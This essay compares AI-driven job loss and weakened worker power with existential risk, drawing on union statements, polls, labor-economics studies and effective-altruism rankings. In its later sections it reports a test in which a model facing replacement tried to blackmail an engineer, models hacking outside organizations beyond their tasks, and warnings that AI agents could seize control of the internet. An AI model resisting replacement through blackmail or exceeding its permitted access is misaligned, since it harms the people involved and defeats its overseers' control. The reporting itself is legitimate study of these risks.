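# Are labor displacement and worker power more urgent AI issues than existential risk?

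## What do the two sides claim, and who holds which view?

People who want governments to act on AI disagree about which problems to take up first. Trade unions and many scholars of work start with job loss, surveillance at work and bargaining power. Another group, in which computer scientists are prominent, starts with the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes decisions out of human hands. The two groups compete for seats at summits, legislators' time and press attention, so the ranking matters in practice even for people who care about both.

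Labor displacement means machines taking over tasks or jobs that people were paid to do. Economists often measure a job's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, because a highly exposed bookkeeper may lose the job or may just do it faster. Worker power is workers' ability to influence pay, conditions and the use of technology. It comes from law, the scarcity of their labor and unions, which act mainly through collective bargaining, the negotiation of a binding contract with one or more employers. Workers can lose power without losing their jobs. The usual example is algorithmic management, software that hires, schedules, monitors, rates or dismisses workers, or helps managers do so. A warehouse that installs it may employ as many people as before but give them much less say over how fast they work.

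An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers mass death or social collapse whether or not humanity could recover, so a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A slower scenario is gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces the people institutions depend on and humans gradually lose influence over those institutions. This would happen partly through the labor market, which is one reason the two subjects overlap more than the division between the two camps suggests.

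### Four meanings of "more urgent"

Calling one problem more urgent than another can mean that it would do more harm, is more likely, will come sooner, or that an extra hour or dollar spent on it would achieve more. Extinction would do more harm almost by definition, but job loss is more likely, since some of it is close to certain.

Preventing a harm can require action long before the harm occurs. A flood expected in twenty years may require starting a dam this year, while unemployment insurance may partly repair the harm from a layoff next spring after it happens. The fact that a problem is already happening is therefore a good reason to act on it now, but it does not show that a later problem can wait.

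Two people can agree on every fact and still rank the problems differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two officials both believe AI will put five million people out of work within five years and has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within thirty. They also agree on what a certain budget would achieve. Spending it on labor policy would spare a million workers a long spell of unemployment. Spending it on safety research would cut the chance of extinction by a thousandth, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.001).

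One official compares 80,000 deaths with a million spells of unemployment and funds the safety research. The other accepts the arithmetic but funds the labor policy, perhaps because she thinks a government's duty to people it can certainly help outweighs a small improvement in everyone's odds. A third official might also count the future generations lost to extinction and find 80,000 far too low. Employment statistics and AI benchmarks would not resolve their disagreement.

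In real disputes, the parties usually also disagree about the facts, and they often do not say which of the four meanings they intend.

### Two documents of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run companies that build frontier AI.

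The signatories compared extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not rank it above job loss, and they called it "a" global priority rather than the top one. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), there is a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and people find the most severe ones difficult to raise. Signatory Scott Niekum, who heads a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also spoke publicly about existing harms. In NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, he said that facial recognition works worse on Black people and has led to false arrests, and he complained that researchers had understudied both short-term and long-term harms.

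The unions' best-known reply came five months later. The British government had invited political leaders and technology executives to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the Monday before it opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. According to the TUC, the signatories included the AFL-CIO (the largest union federation in the United States), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. UNI Global Union, another international federation, also signed, and its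 general secretary, Christy Hoffman, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful".

The letter's signatories objected that a few corporations were helping to write rules for their own products while the "communities and workers most affected" were left out. They also objected that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems when millions of people were feeling other harms "in the here and now". They named dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and the squeezing out of small businesses and artists while a handful of technology companies gained power.

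Mass unemployment is not on that list. The one item that clearly concerns employees is dismissal by algorithm, which is about who decides and how. Kate Bell of the TUC made the same point when she said AI was already affecting "how we're hired and who gets fired". In 2023, the labor side's case was more about worker power than about predicted job losses, so evidence that AI has so far eliminated few jobs would do little to weaken the letter's argument.

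The signatories also wrote that dealing with present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", but they did not explain how. One plausible mechanism is that the inspectors, disclosure duties and liability rules a state sets up to police hiring software would already exist, with staff and legal precedent, when something worse came along. It is unclear whether an inspectorate trained on hiring software would be any use against a system that hides its abilities from its testers, and the letter contains no argument on that point.

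The documents contradict each other less than their reception suggested, and a person could have signed both. They conflict over the word "remote", which is a judgment about likelihood or timing, and over the belief that attention given to extinction was taken from workers.

### What the federations ask for now

The AFL-CIO, which speaks for 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, issued its first general program on AI in October 2025. The AFL-CIO called it the Workers First Initiative on AI. Its eight principles ask for:

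- stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining
- limits on harmful uses of AI at work
- protection of copyright and other intellectual property
- training designed around workers
- a standing voice for workers in AI research and development
- transparency and accountability in AI applications
- good practice in the AI that governments buy
- protection of civil rights and democratic integrity

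At the launch, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." It is safer to read "existential" as emphasis than as a position close to the Center for AI Safety's. She went on to talk about corporations that build systems that "harm workers without accountability", and none of the eight principles deals specifically with extinction or loss of control.

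In June 2026 the AFL-CIO's Executive Council submitted *Resolution 7*, a longer text that repeats the principles and adds a campaign for laws in every state. Job loss is prominent in this text. The council wanted unions to use bargaining, legislation and executive action to prevent it, and wanted government, employers and technology companies to share the cost of a stronger safety net. It demanded that employers in both public services and private firms bargain over the development and deployment of AI. The dangers it listed include lost and degraded jobs, injuries, surveillance, discriminatory pricing and damage to democracy, but human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI-caused mass death do not appear.

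That omission is weak evidence of what union leaders think, because the resolution is about good jobs, along with trade, shipbuilding and electricity prices, and would not be expected to discuss superintelligence. The council also did not repeat the 2023 description of existential risks as remote. It asked that workers decide "how and whether" AI is developed, which could include refusing it on safety grounds. The president of one affiliate, the American Federation of Teachers, has since called for a pause on frontier systems that pose existential risks.

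European unions have concentrated on employment law. The TUC published a draft bill in April 2024 that would make employers consult workers before introducing high-risk AI and would give people a right to human review of an algorithm's decisions. The ETUC and its research arm, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), consider the European Union's 2024 AI Act too weak for workplaces. The act classes much hiring and monitoring software as high-risk, but it leaves most of the checking to the companies that supply the software and creates no new right to bargain over it. The ETUC has asked since 2022 for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and the request does not bind it. Neither the TUC's bill nor the proposed directive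 covers catastrophic risk, but most employment law wouldn't either.

### Why data centers divide American unions

The AFL-CIO's member unions have different stakes in AI. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers are getting work now from the boom in building data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on. Those data centers supply the computing power that may later be used to replace or monitor teachers, writers and call-center staff.

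*Resolution 7* accommodates both. The council resolved to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from recklessly releasing untested technology. It also demanded that data centers be built, operated and maintained in the United States with union labor. It said that data centers and the infrastructure and supply chains behind them already employ "tens of thousands" of union members. That figure includes power-plant and factory workers as well as builders, so it gives little indication of how many construction jobs depend on AI in particular. The council did not ask for a halt to construction, but it attached conditions to further growth. Operators should pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs, disclose more, and meet labor standards in return for subsidies.

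That compromise is getting harder to defend in public. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July 2026, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. The question did not cover reasons, and neighbors may object to noise or electricity bills rather than to AI. Still, a building trades union that defends these projects now goes against local opinion. A pause on frontier AI would probably be even more awkward for such a union, since members could lose work this year to prevent a harm they may consider unlikely.

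### What the public worries about, and what it ranks first

Pollsters rarely ask the same people about both problems, and the results depend heavily on whether respondents can say they worry about both or have to choose one.

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults how important several government aims on AI were. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and that about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. The sampling error was 2.9 points either way, so the two aims were effectively tied. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving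 trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. "Human control" is a milder phrase than "extinction", and some respondents may have been thinking only of lesser harms, such as a chatbot denying an insurance claim.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) reports that voters asked to choose were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. The foundation gave no percentages, so the difference could be slight or large. An earlier and much larger survey points the same way, though it was conducted for an AI company. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and job loss dominated their fears, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

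Many people nevertheless worry about human survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen while thinking it improbable. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. In the March edition of the poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. That figure is not directly comparable to the 73 percent who were at least somewhat concerned about survival, because the samples differ and one question measures expectation while the other measures concern.

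Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27 percent considered it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters both expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" overstates this result, because the question made AI compete with prices, health care and every other political issue. A voter who fears losing a job to AI may also well choose "the economy". The 6 percent therefore shows that AI as a whole ranks low among voters' concerns, but not that voters rank jobs above survival.

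People also view AI's effect on jobs in general differently from its effect on their own. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer sample, 58 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on "employment and jobs" over the next ten years, and 12 percent expected a positive one. In the spring wave, 29 percent were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their own job or hours to AI, although another 30 percent were not working.

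General unease about AI has barely changed in three years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share more concerned than excited at 52 percent in both 2023 and June 2026. Fear that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. This fear doesn't simply follow the fear of job losses. Compared with March 2025, a later YouGov survey that year found more people concerned about the end of the human race and fewer who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

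## How much is AI harming workers, and why do labor scholars stress power?

Employment records do not yet show the mass job loss that people feared in those polls. Economists who have looked for a general loss of jobs to AI in the United States, France and Canada have not found one. Several have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

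### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Average employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. It rose more slowly in the most exposed group, by about 4 percent, but this is far from mass displacement.

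Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The study's best-known number, a 19 percent gap, combines those two changes. If their employment in the exposed groups had also grown 10 percent, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19 percent fewer. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young people's jobs in the exposed groups disappeared. Older workers show no comparable gap.

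By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is widening. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from dismissing more of them. This is a problem for unions, because contracts and redundancy laws protect people who already have jobs, and graduates who never get an interview aren't union members.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but some of their findings fit that explanation well. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist them. The researchers classified the occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The gap remains after they exclude technology firms and adjust for remote work and rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

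Other details fit less well. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. The education result could mean that jobs for graduates slumped for some reason other than AI. It could also mean that AI reduced those jobs, because AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach. The researchers' estimates that try to account for each firm's overall hiring point the same way, but they depend more on technical choices than they used to, which is probably the best reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure.

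If AI were shutting recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should be rising. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no spike compared with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change these findings. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café is missing from a software firm's payroll without being unemployed. The household survey may also be too small to detect a modest effect.

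The French results resemble the American ones. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, so part of the fall came from people staying in their jobs and leaving fewer vacancies for newcomers.

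Bergeaud and colleagues also compared firms by how much AI they reported using, and found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users and other firms. Reported use is closer to actual use than an exposure score is, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide jobs that AI removed.

The case that AI is harming workers is weakest in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported the conclusion of a Statistics Canada study in November. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects the whole market, such as a weak economy. AI could still have had an additional effect in exposed jobs. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting hired in highly exposed occupations than in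 others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal. But they date the rise in unemployment risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

AI has probably caused part of the fall in young people's hiring in the United States, where their employment in jobs less exposed to AI grew over the same period. The size of AI's effect is unknown, and the case is weaker in Canada.

### Exposure estimates and executives' forecasts

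Many of the much larger numbers in the press are estimates of exposure. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Gmyrek and colleagues (2025) estimated that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category. In *Gen-AI*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) put the exposed share at almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies. The teams defined exposure differently. The ILO team scored the tasks that make up each job, while the IMF team counted an occupation as exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations.

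Neither team was forecasting job loss, and the IMF team thought that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies stood to benefit. Suppose AI lets an accountant do a client's books in half the time, and the firm halves its fee. The firm needs as many accountants as before if the lower price doubles its number of clients, but only half as many if it brings in no new ones. Exposure is the same in both cases. The result also depends on what AI costs to run and on whether the law or the customer requires a person.

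Layoff announcements are not a much better guide. The first redundancies attributed to AI have mainly been in finance and IT, but the French Treasury warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that employers sometimes blame AI for dismissals they are making for other reasons. The Treasury also considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms use it intensively.

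The most alarming forecasts come from people who sell AI. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (VandeHei and Allen, 2025, *Behind the Curtain*). He gave no probability for this. The forecast has been much repeated, and some later reports dropped "entry-level", which extends it from people starting their careers to office workers in general. The narrower version is the right one, since Amodei kept the word when he repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

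Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some kinds of work, including customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". By May 2026 he had softened his predictions of job loss. The milder view fits the data better so far. Up to 2026, employment of older customer service representatives held fairly steady or grew, and the losses were among young workers, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

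It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, which runs to May 2030. The American gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that rate it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, well short of half, but a constant rate is a poor assumption when the technology is improving this fast. The gap is also measured relative to other young workers, so it doesn't count jobs eliminated.

Employers expect a milder effect on jobs than Amodei does. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. Firms do the hiring and firing, so their expectations are some evidence, though they may know less than Amodei about what the next systems will be able to do. Amodei and Altman gain when customers believe AI can replace staff and lose when voters fear it, so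 they have something to gain both from warning about job losses and from softening those warnings.

### How automation affects total pay

Counting jobs leaves out what they pay. The standard way for economists to think about both is a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which they set out for general readers in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Total wages are then labor's share of income multiplied by total output:

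total wages = labor's share × output

When machines take over a task that people used to do, labor's share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows, and so does demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers created work for programmers. New tasks raise labor's share again, which is the reinstatement effect.

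In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100 and a labor share of 0.6, wages total 60. If automation cuts the share to 0.5, output has to reach 120 for wages to total 60 (0.5 × 120). At 2 percent growth a year, that 20 percent rise takes just over nine years. Workers as a group then earn the same as they did at the start, while owners' income has risen from 40 to 60. If new tasks bring labor's share back up to 0.55, output only has to reach about 109.

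In the model, automation can therefore make workers richer or poorer. The worst case is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology, such as the self-checkout till, which is just good enough to replace people but barely raises output. An AI system that made firms vastly more productive could be better for total wages than one that was only slightly cheaper than call center staff, even if the first system took over more tasks.

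Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987, displacement by automation reduced demand for American labor by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred these figures from changes in labor's share of income within industries. That share can also fall because unions have weakened or a few firms dominate a market, so some of the decline they attributed to automation may have come from workers losing bargaining power.

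### Who decides what AI is for

The model doesn't determine how much effort goes into replacing people and how much into creating new tasks for them. Acemoglu and two other economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Simon Johnson and David Autor, argue that this is a choice made mostly by executives and investors. A hospital could buy AI that helps nurses make diagnoses they used to leave to doctors, or AI that schedules nurses, times them and cuts their number. Nurses with some say over the purchase would presumably push for the former.

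In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Of the types of technical change they distinguish, only the creation of new tasks reliably does this. They expect the market to produce too little of it and want governments to correct that.

Taxes are one reason to think the market is tilted toward automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. At those rates, a firm can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job slightly worse.

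Acemoglu and Johnson make the historical case for the importance of power in *Power and Progress* (2023). In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, textile machines raised output a great deal while wages hardly rose. Wages began to rise steadily around the mid-nineteenth century, as workers gained unions and, later, the vote. But railways and other new industries were creating new kinds of work at about the same time, so it is unclear from this history how much of the improvement was due to power and how much to new tasks.

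It is also less clear that anyone can steer AI as the argument requires. Unlike a loom, which does one thing, a general-purpose model that can help a nurse with a diagnosis may make the diagnosis alone a version later, and the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that can do nearly everything. Governments could still use taxes, licensing and bargaining rights to influence how employers deploy such a system, but they would have less influence over what it can do.

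The objection is stronger if those companies succeed. Workers can bargain because an employer who loses them loses output. If AI does an hour of someone's work equally well for three dollars, the employer has no commercial reason to pay twenty, and a strike only leads the employer to switch to AI sooner. Workers in such an economy would gain very little power from withholding their labor, and the advice to strengthen unions would eventually stop being useful.

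I think this changes the argument for worker power but doesn't defeat it. Strikes may stop working later, so workers have reason to use them now, while employers still need people, to win things that don't depend on their labor being scarce, such as legal rights or a share in ownership.

Older workers in exposed jobs, whose employment has held up, are better placed to do that than graduates looking for a first job. Laws and votes might lose their force if the economy no longer needed most people, and that is a question about human control as much as about labor.

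### Harm without job loss

Algorithmic management can lower workers' pay as well as reduce their control over their work. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) examines how this happened to Uber drivers in Britain. It uses records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who obtained them from Uber using their data protection rights. In 2023, Uber switched to an algorithm that sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

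After the change, Uber's median cut rose from 25 to 29 percent of the fare, and on some trips Uber took more than half. On a £20 fare, a driver who used to keep £15 would keep £14.20. Drivers also spent more of their time waiting, and their pay became harder to predict. The drivers in the study were volunteers, and comparing before and after cannot fully separate the algorithm's effect from other changes, such as more drivers competing for trips. Uber is also an extreme case, because most employees have a contract that fixes their pay. Still, none of this would appear in employment statistics, and a driver could not have discovered it from a single trip.

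Some of the worst conditions are in the work that goes into AI itself. In a *Time* investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) described people in Kenya who read and labeled passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour from a contractor, Sama, whose contracts with OpenAI specified $12.50 an hour. This was safety work, because OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT.

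Content moderators, who remove such material from social media, report similar injuries. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and Sama, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to have been hurt than those who don't, so we can't infer from this figure how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

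AI companies have since given some of the rating work to other AI systems and hired better-paid specialists for some of the rest. But they still use human judgments to teach models what to refuse and to check whether the training worked. Raters who are exhausted and afraid to question instructions will probably make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes may affect how the model behaves.

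## Why do others put catastrophe first, and could job loss lead to it?

People who put catastrophe first mostly accept that some workers will lose their jobs to AI, but they think extinction should still come first for four reasons. Extinction is irreversible, while a laid-off worker may find another job or get compensation. It would affect everyone, and its probability is not negligible. Few people are working to prevent it, so one more person can make a bigger difference.

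An example in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, shows how much irreversibility can matter. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the second war is about 1 percent worse. If everyone who might be born later also counts, the second war is far worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

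The probability is harder to establish. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behavior that looks right to them, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. A system trained to pursue long-term goals may learn to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. It may also learn to behave well only when someone is checking. In a test at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read emails indicating that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In most runs, it tried to blackmail him. Researchers designed the scenario to elicit this kind of behavior, so the test shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

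Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 percent.

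80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people do research on keeping AI under control, and compares this with climate change, global health and welfare spending. A more relevant comparison here would be with the number of people who work on AI and labor policy, which could also be small. The shortage may not last. EA Funds, which makes grants to new projects, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early money going to work on AI's effects on society.

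### Where job loss comes in the rankings

80,000 Hours and EA Funds belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours had three problems nearly tied at the top of its list: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change ranked lower. Job loss was not on the list and appeared in the guide mainly as a reason for readers to choose their skills carefully.

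80,000 Hours calls widespread unemployment "a serious possibility" with severe consequences, but thinks that focusing on it misses "an even bigger story", the transformation of society by machines that can do most human work. An older reason it ranks domestic unemployment low is that money does more good abroad, since someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people. It thinks global health might be its top problem if it gave up its views on AI, future generations and animals, so a reader who rejects its fears about AI won't necessarily share the unions' priorities.

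80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much one more person could achieve, given what everyone else is doing. Its list is not a plan for a government's budget, and the organization acknowledges that the world would stop functioning if everyone worked on preventing an AI takeover.

Coefficient Giving, one of the movement's largest funders, handles the two subjects separately and publishes no explicit ranking of them. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* describes a fund that has made more than 570 grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving offered a further $10 million to $30 million for work on effects short of catastrophe, especially in poorer countries. The call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, suggests projects such as tracking jobs and hours in outsourced call centers, or helping a government redesign cash payments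 for people whose work disappears.

Labor shares that money with medicine and several other subjects. The catastrophe fund's page gives no dollar total, so the two budgets can't be compared. But the funder's catastrophic-risk staff say they focus on "the most severe harms that affect the most people" (Coefficient Giving, *Navigators Incubator*). That principle would usually put extinction ahead of job loss.

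### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Suppose a research program cuts the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.99 percent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

"Expected" means an average over everything that might happen. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the program makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everyone.

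80,000 Hours reports that some health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. Saving 800,000 lives at that price would cost $2.4 billion, so the research program saves more lives per dollar if it costs less than that. But if it achieves only a hundredth of the intended reduction, it saves 8,000 expected lives and has to cost less than $24 million to do better than the charities.

The comparison with labor policy changes just as much. Suppose the same money could spare a million people a long spell of unemployment. For each expected death the research would have prevented, labor policy would spare 1.25 people unemployment in the first case and 125 in the second. Someone could reasonably fund the research in the first case and the labor policy in the second.

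If future generations count, reducing extinction risk is worth far more than any labor program could be. 80,000 Hours offers a deliberately oversimplified figure of a million future generations over 100 million years. If each had 8 billion people, cutting that risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800 billion expected lives, and a hundredth of that cut would still save 8 billion.

But this calculation assumes that humanity, if it survives AI, will survive everything else for 100 million years. It also counts people who would never be born the same as people who would die, and philosophers disagree about whether those losses are comparable.

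### Guesses, present harms and doing both

The most common objection is that the probabilities are guesses. This is true, and nobody can check them against past cases because humanity has never gone extinct. Defenders reply that people who ignore the risk are also guessing, since they assume the probability is close to zero. They add that even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent implies about 30 million expected deaths.

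That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address how much the program *reduces* the risk. The example depends on that number, and there is far less evidence for it. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health. The program could even do harm, because research that makes AI more reliable also makes it easier to sell and may speed up the race to build more powerful systems.

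Critics also object that calculations like these could justify neglecting any present harm. With 800 billion lives at stake, a donor could ignore a famine to fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of working, because it would still save 800,000 lives in expectation. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risks would plausibly remain the top priority even if only people alive today counted, provided that AI able to do most human work could arrive as soon as 2030. This version of the argument avoids the objection and is easier to defend, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that a cheap and effective labor program might sometimes take priority.

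Finally, a society can pursue both aims. 80,000 Hours replies that resources are limited, and that people who refuse to compare problems still choose between them, but with less thought. This is right for a graduate with one career or a donor with one budget, but much less persuasive for a country. The United States has a labor force of about 170 million, so 10,000 people could move into AI safety with almost no effect on labor inspection.

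### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, although observers pointed out that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

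These incidents show that AI agents can break into real organizations without being asked to, and that leading companies have failed to contain their experiments. The missing guardrails make the incidents weaker evidence about the products customers use, but they don't excuse the companies' failure to contain the experiments.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to keep operating while people tried to shut it down, and would need a way to reach people far from any computer, such as an engineered disease. None of the incidents disclosed in July involved either. They do count against the view that AI only does what its users ask.

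On 9 September, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company was "trying its best". His estimate is at least 26 times the superforecasters' estimate and covers a much shorter period.

Hubinger has an advantage over them, since he works at a company that builds frontier AI and they made their forecasts in 2022. But people who already fear AI are presumably more likely to become safety researchers, and he has no record of similar events to calculate a probability from. His estimate is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it isn't enough to establish how likely extinction is.

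Three days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to ABC7 San Francisco, he warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be able to take control of the internet within six months to a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should continue but be "slower than it otherwise could be".

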